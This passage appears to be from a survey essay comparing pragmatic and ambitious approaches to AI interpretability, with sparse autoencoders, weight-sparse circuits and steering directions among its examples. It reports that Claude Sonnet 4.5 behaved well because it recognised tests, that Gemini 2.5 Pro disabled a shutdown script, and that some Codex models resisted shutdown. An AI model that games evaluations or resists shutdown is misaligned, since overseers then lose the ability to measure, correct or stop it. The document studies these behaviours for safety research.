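Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) made the lesson a general policy. It recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then find a *proxy task*, a measurable test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. They should try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop complicated ones only when the simple ones fail.

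The main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because it recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs gave no better results. This made the evaluation useful again, even though the researchers understood little of what was happening inside Sonnet.

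In another case, DeepMind's team did not need access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which took priority, finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

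The team's argument is strongest when it combines such successes with reasons to think that full reverse engineering is out of reach. Concepts overlap in superposition, sometimes across several layers. SAEs leave persistent errors, and larger SAEs find concepts that smaller ones missed. Models can also compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes it harder to learn what the part did. Modern systems add long chains of reasoning, conversations and calls to outside tools, so even a complete account of one pass through the network would leave much to explain. The team doesn't rule out full reverse engineering and wants some researchers to keep trying, but it sees no need to wait for them to succeed.

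The researchers picture a neural network as a readable structure that drives the main behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. They are comfortable with methods that "ignore/bound" this tail, but the two options are very different for an auditor. Bounding the tail, by proving that the unexplained heuristics never cause serious harm, would meet the fourth prerequisite without explaining everything, whereas ignoring it could leave a hidden objective undetected.

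The Sonnet result also shows that a crude direction supports some conclusions better than others. Steering with one was enough to expose misaligned behaviour. DeepMind notes that the direction itself might have contained concepts that caused the misbehaviour, but doubts that it did. If the rate had stayed at 0%, the experiment would have been much weaker evidence that Sonnet was safe, because the direction might have removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested.

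Nanda had already lowered his expectations by July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him. The interview's introduction suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful if other methods filled the gaps. That would help a lot in everyday monitoring, but less in an audit, where the missed concepts could be the ones that matter.

### The objection from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further than DeepMind in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.

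Their main argument is that an advanced model is too large for a short explanation to capture. Its weights take up terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph at a time. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. Shorter explanations also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

The point about unusual cases is hard to answer, as the short description of Llama's calendar arithmetic showed. But the comparison with a paragraph sets an unreasonable standard. Programmers can repair an operating system by reading the relevant part, even though none of them can hold the whole system in mind. A model may also reuse its parts, so explaining one mechanism can cover several behaviours. Llama, for example, uses largely the same neurons to add months, weekdays and hours.

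Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. Some maps that supposedly showed which parts of a picture mattered to an image classifier barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. A months-long study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, found components involved in one task, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Their essay concludes that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent". That was too harsh even in 2025, when Gurnee and colleagues used their knowledge of Haiku's counting heads to find a new way to disrupt its line breaks.

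They instead recommend *representation engineering*, which reads and changes patterns of activity spread across many neurons. The steering of Sonnet and the probes for hallucinations both work this way. So does much of neural geometry, since a circle of months is a pattern across many neurons. The objection is therefore less of a problem for finding curves than for explaining every operation on them.

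In his 2025 essay for Goodfire, Eric Ho answered the general worry about complexity by pointing to biology, where scientists have made great progress on complex systems with much worse instruments. Researchers can record everything in a neural network and repeat any experiment. That access helps, but Jonas and Kording had it with their microprocessor, and their methods still didn't explain how the chip processed information.

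### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to DeepMind within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and the programmer can easily misunderstand what the program is doing. A debugger shows the program's state directly and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks full understanding would help most with questions that can't be answered from behaviour, such as whether a model is scheming against its developers.

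His other argument is that knowing why a safety method works gives researchers a better chance of predicting whether it will work on the next model, or at least of noticing when it won't. Without that knowledge, they are like a developer who changes settings until a program works and doesn't know what will break it again.

DeepMind's shutdown case partly supports this. The clarified instruction worked every time on Gemini, but the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when given it. DeepMind's team could only speculate about the cause because it had no access to those models' internals.

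One commenter on Gao's post called full understanding unattainable. The commenter argued that answering a question about a model with certainty requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, which requires knowing the whole model. The commenter added that if researchers settle for good but uncertain arguments, their approach is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. Gao says full understanding might not be possible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

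### Models with almost all their weights removed

Gao's best evidence comes from models built to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few connections.

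For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or *circuit*, that could still do the task when everything else was replaced with its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or *dense*, models that predicted text equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer has one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. The whole circuit has nine connections.

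Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far:

$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}b_t$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and, in a simplified version, $b_t$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. If $d$ is above a threshold, the model predicts two closing brackets; otherwise it predicts one. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens gives 0.2, and a flat list with one in ten gives 0.1, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, $d$ falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly predict one closing bracket. Stray opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should make it wrongly predict two.

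Both errors occurred as predicted, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of foresight than the stray `@@` in Haiku, because the researchers could deduce the failure on long lists from how the model calculates depth. The prediction also didn't require a curve, since the model represents depth by the strength of a signal along one direction.

#### What it costs

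Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of comparable ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers haven't managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They say the approach is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model.

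Even the small models are only partly understood. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, spending about a day on each. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and they doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task. They also concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", a view close to Hendrycks and Hiscott's.

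To apply the method to existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. They suggest building a bridged sparse model for one important subject, such as deception, rather than for everything a model does.

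Gao acknowledged in his post that neurons and connections picked at random were much less interpretable than those in the selected circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) addresses this by testing weights one at a time across whole models, and reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights have their own explanation, far more than in the dense models used for comparison. This makes the three worked circuits look less like lucky choices, but it doesn't reduce the compute that sparse models need.

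### Whether SAEs assumed the wrong shapes

Work on neural geometry offers another explanation for DeepMind's disappointment with SAEs. SAEs tend to break curves into pieces, so if models represent many important concepts as curves, the failure of SAEs is a reason to try tools that can capture curves, rather than evidence against understanding models in general. Goodfire came to emphasize geometry gradually. Ho's 2025 essay still presented SAEs as an example of a method that improves with scale, and listed the geometry of representations as one of several open problems.

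*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variation. An SAE can therefore appear to work while missing most of the features. There is a problem with SAEs or with how researchers score them, but the result doesn't show that curvature causes it.

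Curvature is also a poor explanation for the harmful-intent result, because a single straight direction solved that task almost perfectly. Harmful requests may still form a complicated shape, since a flat boundary can separate two curved clouds. But a detector doesn't need to model the shape if the boundary is enough. A fair test of the geometric explanation would give a block-sparse featurizer the same prompts and check whether a few blocks beat a few SAE features on unfamiliar jailbreaks. To be useful for this task, the featurizer would also have to offer something the linear probe doesn't.

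### What would settle the disagreement

The two sides disagree partly about how long partial methods will stay useful. DeepMind's team gives substantial weight to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, arriving within two to five years. It expects the first dangerous systems to resemble today's models, so it prefers to study current frontier models and worries that findings from tiny ones won't carry over. Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models, which would make lasting principles more valuable than quick fixes. Neither side has shown that its results transfer to much more capable systems. The bracket errors carried over from sparse to dense models, but all those models were small.

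They also disagree about how to measure progress. DeepMind's researchers regret having judged SAEs by how well they rebuilt activations, and the 2026 results on artificial data support their view. They want to judge every approach, including full reverse engineering, by how well it performs on tasks. Gao prefers to test explanations directly, for example by replacing a model's activations with the values an explanation predicts and checking whether the model still performs well. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, warns that comparing methods with simple baselines favours whichever ones improve a score, whether or not anyone learns how the model works.

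The two sides are closer on this question than they seem. DeepMind accepts correctly predicting a model's behaviour as a proxy task, and mentions handcrafted inputs that test an explanation by trying to fool the model. The bracket experiment meets that standard. The remaining difficulty is to make such predictions about a behaviour that matters to safety, in a model people use, with less effort than trying many prompts.

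Other work from 2026 gives some support to both sides. The success of varied questioning in *AuditBench* supports DeepMind's advice to start with simple methods. The parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues gives some hope to those who want a full account, although the parts it marks as important still perform much worse than the original model when run alone.
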